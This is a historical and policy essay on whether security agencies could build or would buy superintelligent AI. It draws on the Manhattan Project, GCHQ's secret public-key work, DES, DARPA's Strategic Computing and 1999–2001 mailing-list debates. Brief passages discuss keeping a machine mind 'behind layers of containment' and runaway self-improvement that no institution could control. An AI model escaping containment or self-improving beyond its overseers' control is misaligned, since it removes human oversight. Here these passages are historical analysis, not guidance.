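# Could military and intelligence agencies build superintelligent AI themselves, or only buy it?

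## What it means for an agency to build AI or to buy it

In 2000, superhuman artificial intelligence was a subject for small internet forums, whose members disagreed about where it would first appear. One candidate was a security agency, meaning a state's military or intelligence body. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and makes and breaks codes, had money, secrecy and many mathematicians. On 6 October 2000 J. R. Molloy, a member of the extropians mailing list, suggested that some secret US agency might already have AI of about human ability, or be close to it. Molloy thought whoever got there first would keep quiet, because the best use of such an AI would be to breed a better one. Spudboy100 (2000), in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, answered that the military had little to show for its secret projects, and that anyone hoping to make big money from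 AI would need publicity to win customers.

Whether an agency builds or buys AI affects who would control the first superhuman system. An agency that built one with its own staff could put it to any use its government allowed. If it bought one instead, it would depend on a supplier, who might attach conditions or also sell to others. The choice also affects who else would know the system existed. Poley (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, imagined militaries racing each other while the public still believed that such machines were many decades away. But private developers can also keep their work secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI that companies use only internally, favours giving governments targeted access to information about such systems and giving the general public very little.

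### The basic terms

Near-human AI is AI roughly equal to a capable person across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all of it. This second definition is close to the one in Nick Bostrom's late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Many people expected near-human AI to lead quickly to superintelligence through a "seed AI", which would be designed to improve itself repeatedly. On that view, an agency could get a superintelligence without building one directly if it had the first near-human system and exclusive access to it for some time.

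A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, compares the model's predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable machines can run the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller body of data, such as an agency's own reports, and it costs far less than training from scratch.

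A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, calls powerful open-weight models with both civilian and harmful uses "open foundation models". A developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

### The organisations

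The NSA employs its own scientists. NSA's *Research Directorate* (2021) describes the directorate as the largest in-house research organisation in the US intelligence community, with experts in fields from mathematics and computer science to neuroscience and linguistics. According to NSA's *Mission-Oriented Research*, the directorate's laboratories cover cybersecurity, telecommunications and the physical sciences, including quantum and high-performance computing. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart.

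By contrast, DARPA, the US military's research agency, performs no research itself and runs no laboratories, despite its reputation as the birthplace of the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) counted a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers who generally stay for three to five years. The managers pick ideas and pay companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federal laboratories to pursue them. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026 and a request for $5.039 billion for 2027.

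In the same thread, Molloy (2000) cited the Golem Project as evidence of secret military AI. DARPA funded the project, and Brandeis University hosted it on a public website. This is good evidence that the military funded AI research, but not that any agency had AI researchers of its own.

Another kind of body is the government laboratory run by a contractor, officially called a "federally funded research and development center". *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) counts 41 of them, sponsored by 12 federal agencies. They go back to the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to support work on the atomic bomb. Many people believed then, and still do, that the government's inflexibility made it hard to recruit scientists, and many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor. These centres spent over $31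 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, including $3.9 billion at Los Alamos and $1.4 billion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The Center for Communications and Computing, which the Institute for Defense Analyses runs for the Department of Defense, spent $85 million, but the published figure does not show what the centre was working on.

Finally, a defence ministry can simply buy AI. Buying is now the official preference in Washington. *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* (Green, 2026) describes a "commercial first" policy that the secretary of defense announced in November 2025, under which the Pentagon looks for commercial products first.

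### Six arrangements between building and buying

"Build or buy" therefore covers at least six arrangements, which differ in who employs the researchers, who owns what they make, and who can refuse a particular use of it.

| Arrangement | Who employs the researchers | Who owns the result | Who can refuse a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-house building | The agency | The agency | Only the agency and those with legal authority over it |
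| 2. Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The contractor | The government has most of the facilities; the contract settles rights in the results | Mainly the government; the contractor can give up the contract |
| 3. Research paid for but done outside | A university or company | Usually the university or company, with a licence for the government | The researchers' employer can turn down further work, but the licence stands |
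| 4. Adapting someone else's model | The developer for the original, the agency or a contractor for the changes | Divided between them | Depends on who holds the weights |
| 5. Plain purchase or licence | The supplier | Usually the supplier | The supplier, within the contract |
| 6. Taking over a company | The company under state direction, or the state | The state, or the company under state control | The government, though researchers can resign |

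Molloy's suggestion most naturally brings to mind an agency building AI in-house. The agency could do this as a black project, a government project whose existence or budget is secret. Then even the people with legal authority to stop a particular use of the AI might not know about it.

Using a contractor-run laboratory is closer to an agency building AI itself than the word "contractor" suggests. The government directs the research, usually over decades, and can change the operator while keeping the laboratory. It did this at Los Alamos in 2018 after health and safety problems and other concerns, although Gallo notes that the University of California belonged to both the outgoing and the incoming management. However, federal rules reserve such laboratories for needs that an agency's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet as effectively, and forbid them to use their privileged access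 to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. On a plain reading, these rules make it legally awkward to set up a laboratory to build a general AI model of a kind that several companies already sell.

Research done outside is where ownership surprises people most. Under US defence contracts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property and Technical Data in DOD Acquisitions* (2022) explains, the company generally keeps title to its technical data and grants the government a licence. The breadth of the licence depends mostly on who paid:

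- If the government paid for all the development, it gets unlimited rights to use the data and pass them on.
- If both paid, the default is "government purpose rights", which let the government share the data with other contractors for its own purposes but not for commercial ones.
- If the company paid for everything, it may restrict release, apart from certain items such as what a customer needs to install, operate and maintain the product.

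Similarly, a contractor may keep the patent on an invention made with federal money, and the agency gets to use it for free. The law also generally bars the Pentagon from requiring a contractor to give up its data rights. Paying for an AI system therefore does not make an agency its owner, and a system that begins as the third arrangement can end as the fifth. The Maven Smart System, a command platform that the US military uses for targeting, is an example. According to Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir, the data analytics company that built it, owns it and licenses it to the military.

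When an agency adapts an existing model, another organisation has already paid for the original training, which is the most expensive part of the work. The agency adds fine-tuning, its own data and its own software. If it has downloaded an open-weight model onto its own machines, the developer may still have licence terms but cannot shut the model off. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access, whatever the agency has added. The agency can correctly call the adaptation its own, but it might not have been able to make the original model.

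The supplier keeps the most leverage under a plain licence. Toh and Mullins describe the US military as mostly renting its AI, which leaves it with limited means of controlling or overseeing the models it relies on. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls setting rules this way "regulation by contract" and judges it profoundly inadequate. The supplier's leverage is limited if the customer can get a comparable model from a competitor and install it in reasonable time.

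A state that cannot get what it wants by contract can try compulsion. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) refers to reported threats to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government power over industrial production in the name of national defence. Using the Act would fall short of a takeover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that it works mainly by making companies fill government orders first. The same paper expects a partnership in which the companies profit, because the government would want willing help from the people who know how to do the work. A government can also control companies without owning them. During the Second World War, US planners allocated scarce materials and set prices and wages for firms that stayed private. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025)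 imagines something similar for AI, a single project under direct government control without literal nationalisation of the companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalisation, a public-private partnership and an independent government project as separate options, and only the last of these could amount to in-house building.

### Capacity and incentive

Whether an agency could build superintelligence depends on its capacity, meaning its talent, money, computing power and ability to organise them. Whether it would want to, and would start early enough, depends on its incentives. An agency with brilliant staff may see no reason to build a general intellect, while another that badly wants one may be unable to hire the people it needs.

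The NSA has a strong claim to mathematical talent. On an archived web page, it describes itself as the largest employer of mathematicians in the country. In 2026 it was advertising for mathematicians with experience in generative AI and machine-learning security, at $132,751 to $197,200 a year, subject to a background investigation and a polygraph test. The agency therefore has, or at least seeks, in-house staff in the right field. But the notice lists general duties, such as creating algorithms and data models, analysing protocols and developing software, and none of them points to training a frontier model. Skill in cryptography also does not necessarily transfer to running a training job on thousands of chips.

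Computing power is easier to count, at least where it is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted from governments to companies, and that the most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost only about $600 million each. DARPA's entire 2026 budget would buy about seven of them. Both machines are in contractor-run laboratories, Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, so even the US government's best-known computing strength falls under the second arrangement. These counts call for some caution because they would miss a secret machine, though a very large one would still have to get chips and electricity from somewhere.

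How much capacity an agency needs depends on the arrangement. An agency that builds AI in-house needs the full capacity to develop it. One that licenses AI needs money and enough expertise to judge the product. One that takes over a developer needs legal authority and a way to keep the researchers from leaving. Showing that the NSA could not train a frontier model therefore does little to settle whether the US government could end up controlling one.

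An agency's incentive is harder to observe. The NSA's stated missions are signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which a better translator or code-breaking tool would clearly serve. The case for an AI with general intelligence is less direct, and an agency might not see it until somebody else was close to having one. In 1999 Jeff Davis, another member of the extropians list, expected a government programme to begin in earnest once machine intelligence looked attainable "by anyone else", and then to proceed cautiously behind layers of containment. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, replied that runaway self-improvement was inherent in the technology and that no institution could keep it gradual.

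If Davis was right about the trigger and Yudkowsky about the speed, an agency that waited for a rival would have very little time to assemble its own team and machines. It would have a better chance if it took over the rival, provided the rival was a company within its country's reach, because the company would already have the researchers, weights and chips in one place.

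## What security agencies had built by the end of the 1990s

In 2000, people who thought a security agency could quickly assemble a large technical team to build AI could point to the atomic bomb. They could also point to cryptography, where agencies had kept important mathematics secret for years. Sceptics could point to DARPA, which spent about a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to produce machine intelligence, but the programme ended without producing it.

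### The atomic bomb

The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 and tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. By the end of 1945 the project had cost roughly $2 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money. Its workforce peaked in 1944 at around 125,000 people, most of whom built or ran factories. Most of the budget went to the plants that separated bomb-grade uranium at Oak Ridge and made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, received about 4 per cent.

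The Army did very little of the research. General Leslie Groves and his staff chose sites, set priorities and enforced secrecy, while universities and companies did most of the technical work under contract. The University of Chicago ran the laboratory in which Enrico Fermi's team produced the first sustained chain reaction in December 1942, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main plants at Oak Ridge. The government owned the sites, the machinery and the bombs. This is the second arrangement on the scale of six, a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor, extended to a whole industry.

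The bomb is therefore weak evidence that an agency could make a radically new technology with its own staff. It is much better evidence that a government at war can direct outsiders to make one and keep the result. Recent calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI propose roughly this arrangement.

The Manhattan Project was also secret, despite its enormous size. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman learnt the details only after he became president. So a large workforce does not by itself rule out secrecy, at least under wartime censorship. But the secret did leak, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design to the Soviet Union. Outsiders can also draw conclusions when an active field suddenly stops publishing. Earlier, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission,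 and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Cryptography better supports the idea that an agency can have brilliant people hidden inside it. For most of its history, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, and somebody had to deliver that key safely. Public-key encryption makes the delivery unnecessary. Singh explains it with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. Bob leaves copies of his open padlock at post offices everywhere. Alice puts her message in a box and locks it with one of them. Anyone can lock a box this way, but only Bob can open it, because he never gives away the key.

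James Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ that supplied codes to the British government and armed forces. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, showed that this kind of encryption could exist in theory, but not that anybody could build it. Building it required an operation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse without extra information, and neither he nor his colleagues could find one for more than three years.

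The answer came from Clifford Cocks, a Cambridge graduate who had recently joined. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described a method that works as follows:

1. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them private, and sends out their product, N.
2. The sender turns the message into a number smaller than N, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and transmits the remainder.
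3. The receiver, who knows P and Q, can work out a second power that reverses the operation. An eavesdropper who has only N must first find P and Q, which is very hard if the primes are large enough.

In a small example, the primes are 5 and 7, so N is 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises 2 to the power 35, divides by 35, and transmits the remainder, 18. The receiver subtracts 1 from each prime, getting 4 and 6, and finds their lowest common multiple, 12. To decrypt the message, the receiver needs a power that, when multiplied by 35, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 12. Eleven works, because 35 times 11 is 385. Raising 18 to the power 11 and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2. An N of 35 isn't secure because anyone can factor it, but in 1973 nobody could have factored a well-chosen number of two hundred digits.

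Cocks's colleague Williamson (1974) set out a different encryption method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, based on arithmetic in a number system with finitely many elements. His note is dated 21 January 1974, two months after Cocks's.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were the first outside the agencies to suggest public-key encryption, in a paper of April 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a variant. GCHQ had the idea about six years and three months before Diffie and Hellman, and a working method between three and four years before RSA, but it admitted none of this until December 1997. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

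In the meantime GCHQ did very little with it. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that people trying to secure a military did not run into the problems that are obvious to anyone securing business and personal communications. He writes that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys. That seems a little unfair, since Cocks's note opens by saying that the method does away with shared key lists. Schneier's point about digital signatures, which use the same mathematics to prove who sent a message, is stronger. The British did not think of them, and they are now part of the everyday security of the internet. Ellis seems to have agreed that GCHQ did little with the invention. When Diffie met him in 1982, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis revealed nothing except to say "you did more with it than we did".

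Secrecy lasted so long partly because it suited cryptography. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. He wrote this history in 1987, when the idea had been public for eleven years, but officials still decided on balance to keep the history internal, according to GCHQ's introduction, which was copied to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997).

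This story could support either side of an argument about secret AI. Three people inside an agency made one of the century's important discoveries in their field, with no special equipment, and the public heard nothing about it for over two decades. But a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Personal tales from the virtual crypt* thought the British may have invented the idea, but the Americans "made it matter". The agency's lead lasted only a few years, and it hardly used that lead, because the people who could see the idea's uses were outside and had no access to it.

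Schneier pointed out that nobody outside the NSA knew whether it had developed public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British or from academics.

### A method of attack that IBM also knew

In the second famous case from the 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages that pass between a cash machine and the bank's central computer, since a thief who recorded the message authorising a payment could replay it until the machine was empty. IBM put together a team, with some outside consultants, and the NSA gave it technical advice. One member later named ten people on the team. In 1977 the US government adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

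DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks over sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round combines half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The government published the whole procedure but not the reasons for the numbers in the tables, and many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness there.

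The real reason was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis, which Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine combines the same key bits with each message, so the key bits cancel out when the attacker compares the two. The attacker therefore knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing the key.

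This works because the tables are too small for every input difference to produce every output difference with equal probability. For one input difference to the first table, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them comes up for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker combines likely steps like this into a predicted pattern that covers most of the rounds, then encrypts a huge number of pairs. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, it probably followed the pattern, and the attacker can start to deduce bits of the key.

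IBM's team designed the tables to make this attack impractical. One rule prevented any input difference from producing the same output difference in more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each table on the attacker's path cut the chance of success by at least three quarters. Other rules forced the path through many tables, so the best version of the attack in 1994 needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's own machine. Coppersmith reasonably calls this infeasible.

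Coppersmith, who was on the team, says it knew all this by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, the designers kept their criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working out the same attack in 1988, and it appeared in the open literature in 1990, sixteen years after IBM had it. Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES, but outsiders had already found that its tables resisted the attack far better than random ones would, which fits his account. Biham and Shamir added a note about his disclosure to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, just before it went to press.

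The NSA must have known of the attack by the time of those discussions, but Coppersmith does not say whether it knew earlier. An encyclopaedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL summarises the journalist Steven Levy's account, according to which IBM's researchers discovered the attack themselves and the NSA asked them to keep quiet.

If so, the NSA did not have a monopoly on talent even in its own speciality. IBM made the same discovery because a bank was worried about its cash machines. IBM and the NSA shared the sixteen-year lead over the public equally, and it lasted because IBM cooperated. This suggests that a company could make a discovery in AI, tell an agency, and join it in keeping the secret, which is at least as plausible as an agency having a secret AI of its own.

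### DARPA's billion-dollar attempt at machine intelligence

Unlike the bomb and the ciphers, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had to do with building a mind. The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the two historians and then stopped paying them, partly because its managers feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that enemies would use an unfavourable one. According to DARPA's accounts, the programme cost $1,000,417,775.68.

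Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, thought of its Strategic Computing programme as a pyramid. The bottom layer was chip-making services and other equipment for researchers. The next layers up were better chips, then new kinds of computer that used many processors at once, then AI software for seeing, understanding speech and reasoning. Machine intelligence was at the top. Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers generously and see what became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think Congress would pay for that, and insisted on products that the armed services could recognise. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. Japan had just announced a large advanced computing programme of its own, which helped to persuade Congress.

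DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million over 42 months to make the vehicle. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software, and two other companies supplied the route planning. DARPA also paid Carnegie Mellon, MIT and others under a separate vision programme. For the most important software, it relied on two small firms near Stanford, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, one of which had not yet released a product. They were to produce a general-purpose "expert system", a program that stores an expert's rules of thumb as if-then statements and chains them together to reach a conclusion. Existing expert systems each covered one narrow subject, such as infectious diseases, but DARPA wanted a tool that would work for any subject.

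The officer in charge of those two contracts, J. Allen Sears, was a Navy pilot who had retrained as a computer scientist. He seldom visited the companies and followed their work mainly through meetings, usually held every six months, where contractors presented their progress to one another. According to Roland and Shiman, a good manager at such meetings judged the projects partly by which speakers were sweating. The contracts fell under the third of the six arrangements, in which an agency pays others to do research, and this left DARPA with limited knowledge of what it was buying.

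The armed services were more involved in two of the applications. Air Force scientists at a laboratory in Ohio planned the pilot's assistant and ran their own preliminary studies. At Pearl Harbor, the Navy set up a test room next to its operational headquarters, supplied it with the same data the headquarters received, and had serving officers try out each new version of the system.

The results were uneven:

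| Part of the programme | What DARPA wanted | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving land vehicle | A vehicle that could plan and drive its own route, on and off roads | An average of 14 km/h on a test road in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Five linked expert systems that could talk with a pilot and advise on tactics and threats | Some useful components, but no complete assistant |
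| Battle management | Expert systems to track the fleet's readiness and help plan operations | Two systems in use at the Pacific Fleet by the late 1980s |
| General-purpose expert system | One tool for any subject, with up to 30,000 rules | No such tool; contractors wrote separate software for each task |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Goals met or exceeded |
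| Computer vision | A general method for understanding scenes in three dimensions | No general method |

The vehicle is the most detailed example of what went wrong. In May 1985 it covered a kilometre of road in a little under eighteen minutes, slower than walking but, according to DARPA, a hundred times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. Later, mud tracked onto the tarmac by trucks and the shadows of trees disrupted its vision. In autumn, low sun glinting off pebbles in the road surface blinded it. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, and another worked on hills but not on curves. DARPA had estimated that proper vision would take 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second, at a time when suitable machines managed 30 to 40 million.

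DARPA kept adding public demonstrations, which made things worse because Martin Marietta's engineers had to pick whatever would work on the day over anything more general. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, and would be an easy target.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts did not connect. The applications depended on technology that other contractors had not yet invented, and DARPA signed the vehicle's application contract a year or more before some of the research contracts. The programme also went through at least eight management plans in ten years, as one director after another left. Their deeper explanation is that researchers in Strategic Computing still had to invent the parts, and no one could predict when they would. Engineers could plan the Apollo spacecraft, with its seven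 million parts, because every part was either available or within reach.

If poor management was to blame, a more disciplined organisation, such as the NSA, might have succeeded, but if the science was missing, it would have failed too. Missing science fits the evidence better. The speech researchers worked for the same agency through the same upheavals and met their targets. Carnegie Mellon ran its own experimental vehicle, free of Martin Marietta's demonstration schedule, yet in 1991 its researchers still reported that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road.

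Jack Schwartz, the mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had already reached a similar view of expert systems. He thought they succeeded through clever programming within a narrow field and rested on no general principle of intelligence that could be used to build a general-purpose tool. He let the contracts with Teknowledge and IntelliCorp run out. By 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, agreed that the technology of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

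The billion dollars was not wasted. DART, a planning tool from the programme's later years, helped to move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990, and some people say it repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. But DART scheduled transport and was not a general intelligence.

Roland and Shiman found some evidence of secret work outside the public Strategic Computing programme. Kahn had first wanted a self-driving submarine, but gave up the idea because the Navy already had highly classified research on underwater navigation. Sources also told the historians, without showing them documents, that secret money passed both into and out of the programme's budget. Elias Kallis, who had managed programmes in the computing office, estimated that the two flows were about equal. If he was right, the public total is roughly correct, but some of the money voted for Strategic Computing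 paid for work that nobody has identified.

### Expert systems at the NSA and the CIA

The March and April 1986 issue of the NSA's in-house journal, Cryptolog (1986), gives a glimpse of what the agency was doing with AI. It carried an introduction to AI for cryptanalysts and an article titled "Expert Systems--for NSA?", which starts by noting that "expert" had become a profitable word in software advertising and asks whether there is anything useful behind the hype.

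Its answer was a cautious yes. It advised staff who wanted to try to choose a narrow problem, "one that looks too small to bother with", that a human specialist could solve over the telephone, and to avoid anything where a wrong answer could cost lives. The sample program diagnoses faults in a personal computer. For example, if the screen is blank, the power is probably off and the user should switch it on.

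The agency's own experiments were on a similar scale. One employee had written a program for a personal computer that used the agency's published rules to work out how secret a piece of cryptanalytic information was. Researchers in one office were working on several other expert systems, and at least five other offices were running trials. A contractor, Autometric, was building a program of about 200 rules to trace faults in software. It identified the faulty part about half the time and saved roughly four hours of work a week.

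This falls short of a secret machine intelligence. The evidence is limited, because the NSA removed passages from the issue before releasing it, and a well-guarded project would probably not be described in a staff journal, even a classified one. Still, an agency with a large hidden lead in AI would be unlikely to publish an article telling its own cryptanalysts that the field was a "fad of sorts" in industry and government, and that experts disagreed about whether it could deliver on its claims.

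The same issue reprints a memoir of a night shift in 1957, which shows an earlier arrangement in which the NSA bought the hardware and developed the expertise itself. The agency bought its second IBM 704, a million-dollar machine and one of the most powerful computers on the market, before it had many people who could use one. Only one production job was running. The agency gave its staff the machine and a manual and told them to learn.

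By the 1980s the CIA was buying much of the expertise too. *The Divided Mind of...* (Beers, 1987), a magazine article about AI researchers in Silicon Valley, describes Pierre Blais, who worked for the contractor Logicon on a system to "read" messages from all over the world and route them to the right desks at CIA headquarters. Logicon moved him across the country to be near the job. He began to have doubts about the CIA and spoke publicly against its mining of Nicaragua's harbours. The agency withdrew his security clearance in early 1985, and he says an official told him it was because he was too much his own man. The CIA would not comment.

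Others besides Blais had doubts. An engineer at one leading AI firm told Beers that he and fifteen colleagues had asked management for a say before the company bid for Pentagon work, and for an end to new security clearances. Beers's evidence is a few interviews in one part of California, and other people in the same article were delighted with military contracts. Still, the interviews show that a security agency could pay for much of a field without being able to count on the people in it. Military spending on AI was expected to pass $170 million that year, compared with about $6 million from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research.

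Towards the end of Strategic Computing, DARPA started several projects directly useful to intelligence agencies. One applied speech recognition to intercepted radio and telephone messages, another analysed written documents, and a third helped specialists interpret images. An agency that secretly had much better AI would hardly have needed outside help with these tasks.

### What the bomb and the ciphers had that AI lacked

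The Manhattan Project's physicists knew what they were trying to make. German chemists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and by 1942 theorists could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Cocks had a similar advantage on a smaller scale, because Ellis had already proved that what he was looking for could exist. Strategic Computing's planners could list the speeds and vocabularies they wanted, but they had no theory for working out what would add up to an intelligent machine.

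The agencies also had an unusual hold over the physicists and mathematicians they needed. During the war, physicists had strong reasons to work for the government, and military secrecy left them few other ways to keep working on fission. In the early 1970s, a mathematician who wanted to work on ciphers full time had few options outside a signals intelligence agency, though the IBM team was one. AI researchers in the 1980s could work at universities or start-ups. Military grants paid for many of those jobs, but the researchers could publish, change employers or refuse.

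The size of a project also affected whether an agency could do it alone. Two mathematicians and an engineer could invent public-key encryption in an office, so GCHQ needed no contractor and had almost nothing to hide. The bomb needed factories and companies that knew how to run them. In 2000, someone who believed that a seed AI would take a few deep insights and an ordinary computer could therefore imagine the NSA producing one, much as GCHQ had produced Cocks's note. If AI would need vast amounts of equipment, the Manhattan Project was the better model, and the agency would have to share the work with industry. Strategic Computing suggested that neither a few clever people nor a large budget would be enough until somebody solved the underlying scientific problem, and it gave no indication of who that would be.

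This record is also hard to interpret because agencies decide what goes into it. A list of their achievements drawn up in November 1997 would have left out public-key encryption, because GCHQ did not disclose until that December that it had invented the method in the early 1970s.

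## The argument over whether agencies could build it, 1999 to 2001

In August 1999, twenty months after GCHQ's disclosure, members of the extropians mailing list began arguing about whether the military would develop AI first. Extropians hoped that technology would free people from human limits, and they had been discussing superhuman minds for years. They had spent two weeks in September 1998 discussing the "singularity", the writer Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which such minds make the future unpredictable. Finney (1998) discussed the worry that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to insects. Part of the argument about the military later moved to SL4, a smaller list that Yudkowsky ran. Its name stood for "shock level four", the most extreme level on his scale of ideas about the future.

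None of the participants cited a document from inside an agency, and some gave no reasons. In September 1996 James Daugherty asked the extropians whether anyone really thought the first AI would not be a top secret US government project, and predicted that anyone else who came close would be killed. Stephen de Vries suggested that a hacker infect the AI with a virus to make it evolve. The messages from 1999 to 2001 are more useful because their writers gave premises that can be checked.

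### Davis's contained programme

On 3 August 1999 Jeff Davis wrote to a thread comparing AI with "intelligence amplification", or making people themselves smarter. He expected the NSA to have a programme for signals intelligence, the CIA one for analysis, and the armed services others for battlefield command and autonomous weapons. Some of these would aim at AI on purpose and others would drift towards it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

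1. AI would be so valuable militarily that the United States could not let an adversary get it first.
2. A military programme has more resources than a civilian one, the fastest technology, and a "fast lane" past official obstacles.
3. So a contained government programme would begin in earnest once anyone else looked close.

The first premise is a decent reason to think the government would try. Its success would depend on the second premise, and Davis gave no example of that. He just called these the "usual advantages".

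Davis expected the government to recruit Yudkowsky, who was nineteen and had no connection with it, and he did not say that an agency's own staff would do the work. In a second message, on 7 August, he added that the authorities would no more let private people build a superintelligence than a nuclear weapon or a lethal virus, except under contract and the strictest oversight. Work done under contract would not be in-house building. Nobody in these exchanges argued outright that the agencies employed first-rate AI researchers and would use them rather than buy. Davis came closest, but his version leaves room for the agency to bring in most of the talent from outside.

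The second premise looks doubtful on evidence from the same year. In 1999 the CIA funded In-Q-Tel, a venture capital company. According to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2002), it did so because government purchasing was so slow that new electronics or software was out of date by the time the CIA got it. This had not mattered much in the Cold War, when the Russians bought things even more slowly. So one of the agencies that Davis expected to have the best technology was paying to get closer to private firms. This example only concerns purchasing, though, and an agency that buys slowly can still do good research of its own.

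The money was also less secure than Davis assumed. Cole (2002) wrote on the same military news site that Congress was unhappy with how the intelligence agencies spent their research funds, because each agency researched only what its own mission needed and all of them took money from research to buy more of the systems they already had. Cole gave no figures, but if he was right, a general AI project with no product in sight would have been one of the easier ones to take money from.

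### The iceberg

J. R. Molloy agreed with Davis in August 1999 that nobody would have a practical reason to let a machine mind out of secure containment. By 25 September 2000, Molloy was telling the list that the public didn't need to pay for AI because the US military was already spending millions on it. On 6 October, Molloy defended the suggestion that a secret agency might already have near-human AI, citing DARPA's support for the Golem Project and adding that "the rest of the iceberg" was probably out of sight.

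Molloy argued that a much larger secret effort probably existed, because DARPA openly paid for AI research and agencies hid most of what they did. Molloy expected the owner of a superintelligent AI to keep quiet, and so did not count the lack of any sign of success as evidence against a secret effort.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. About nine-tenths of an iceberg is under water, but no such ratio connects an agency's published grants to its secret ones. A visible grant is evidence of a secret AI only if the grant is more likely when such an AI exists than when it doesn't, and DARPA would probably have paid for the Golem Project in either case. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the Department of Defense had been the largest American funder of advanced computer science since the early 1960s.

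Suppose, for example, that somebody in 2000 put the chance of a secret near-human AI at 1 per cent, and thought DARPA had a 95 per cent chance of funding such a project if the secret AI existed and a 90 per cent chance if it did not. By Bayes' rule, learning that DARPA had funded the project should raise the estimate from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. The absence of an announcement should not change the estimate, because an agency would stay silent whether or not it had a secret AI.

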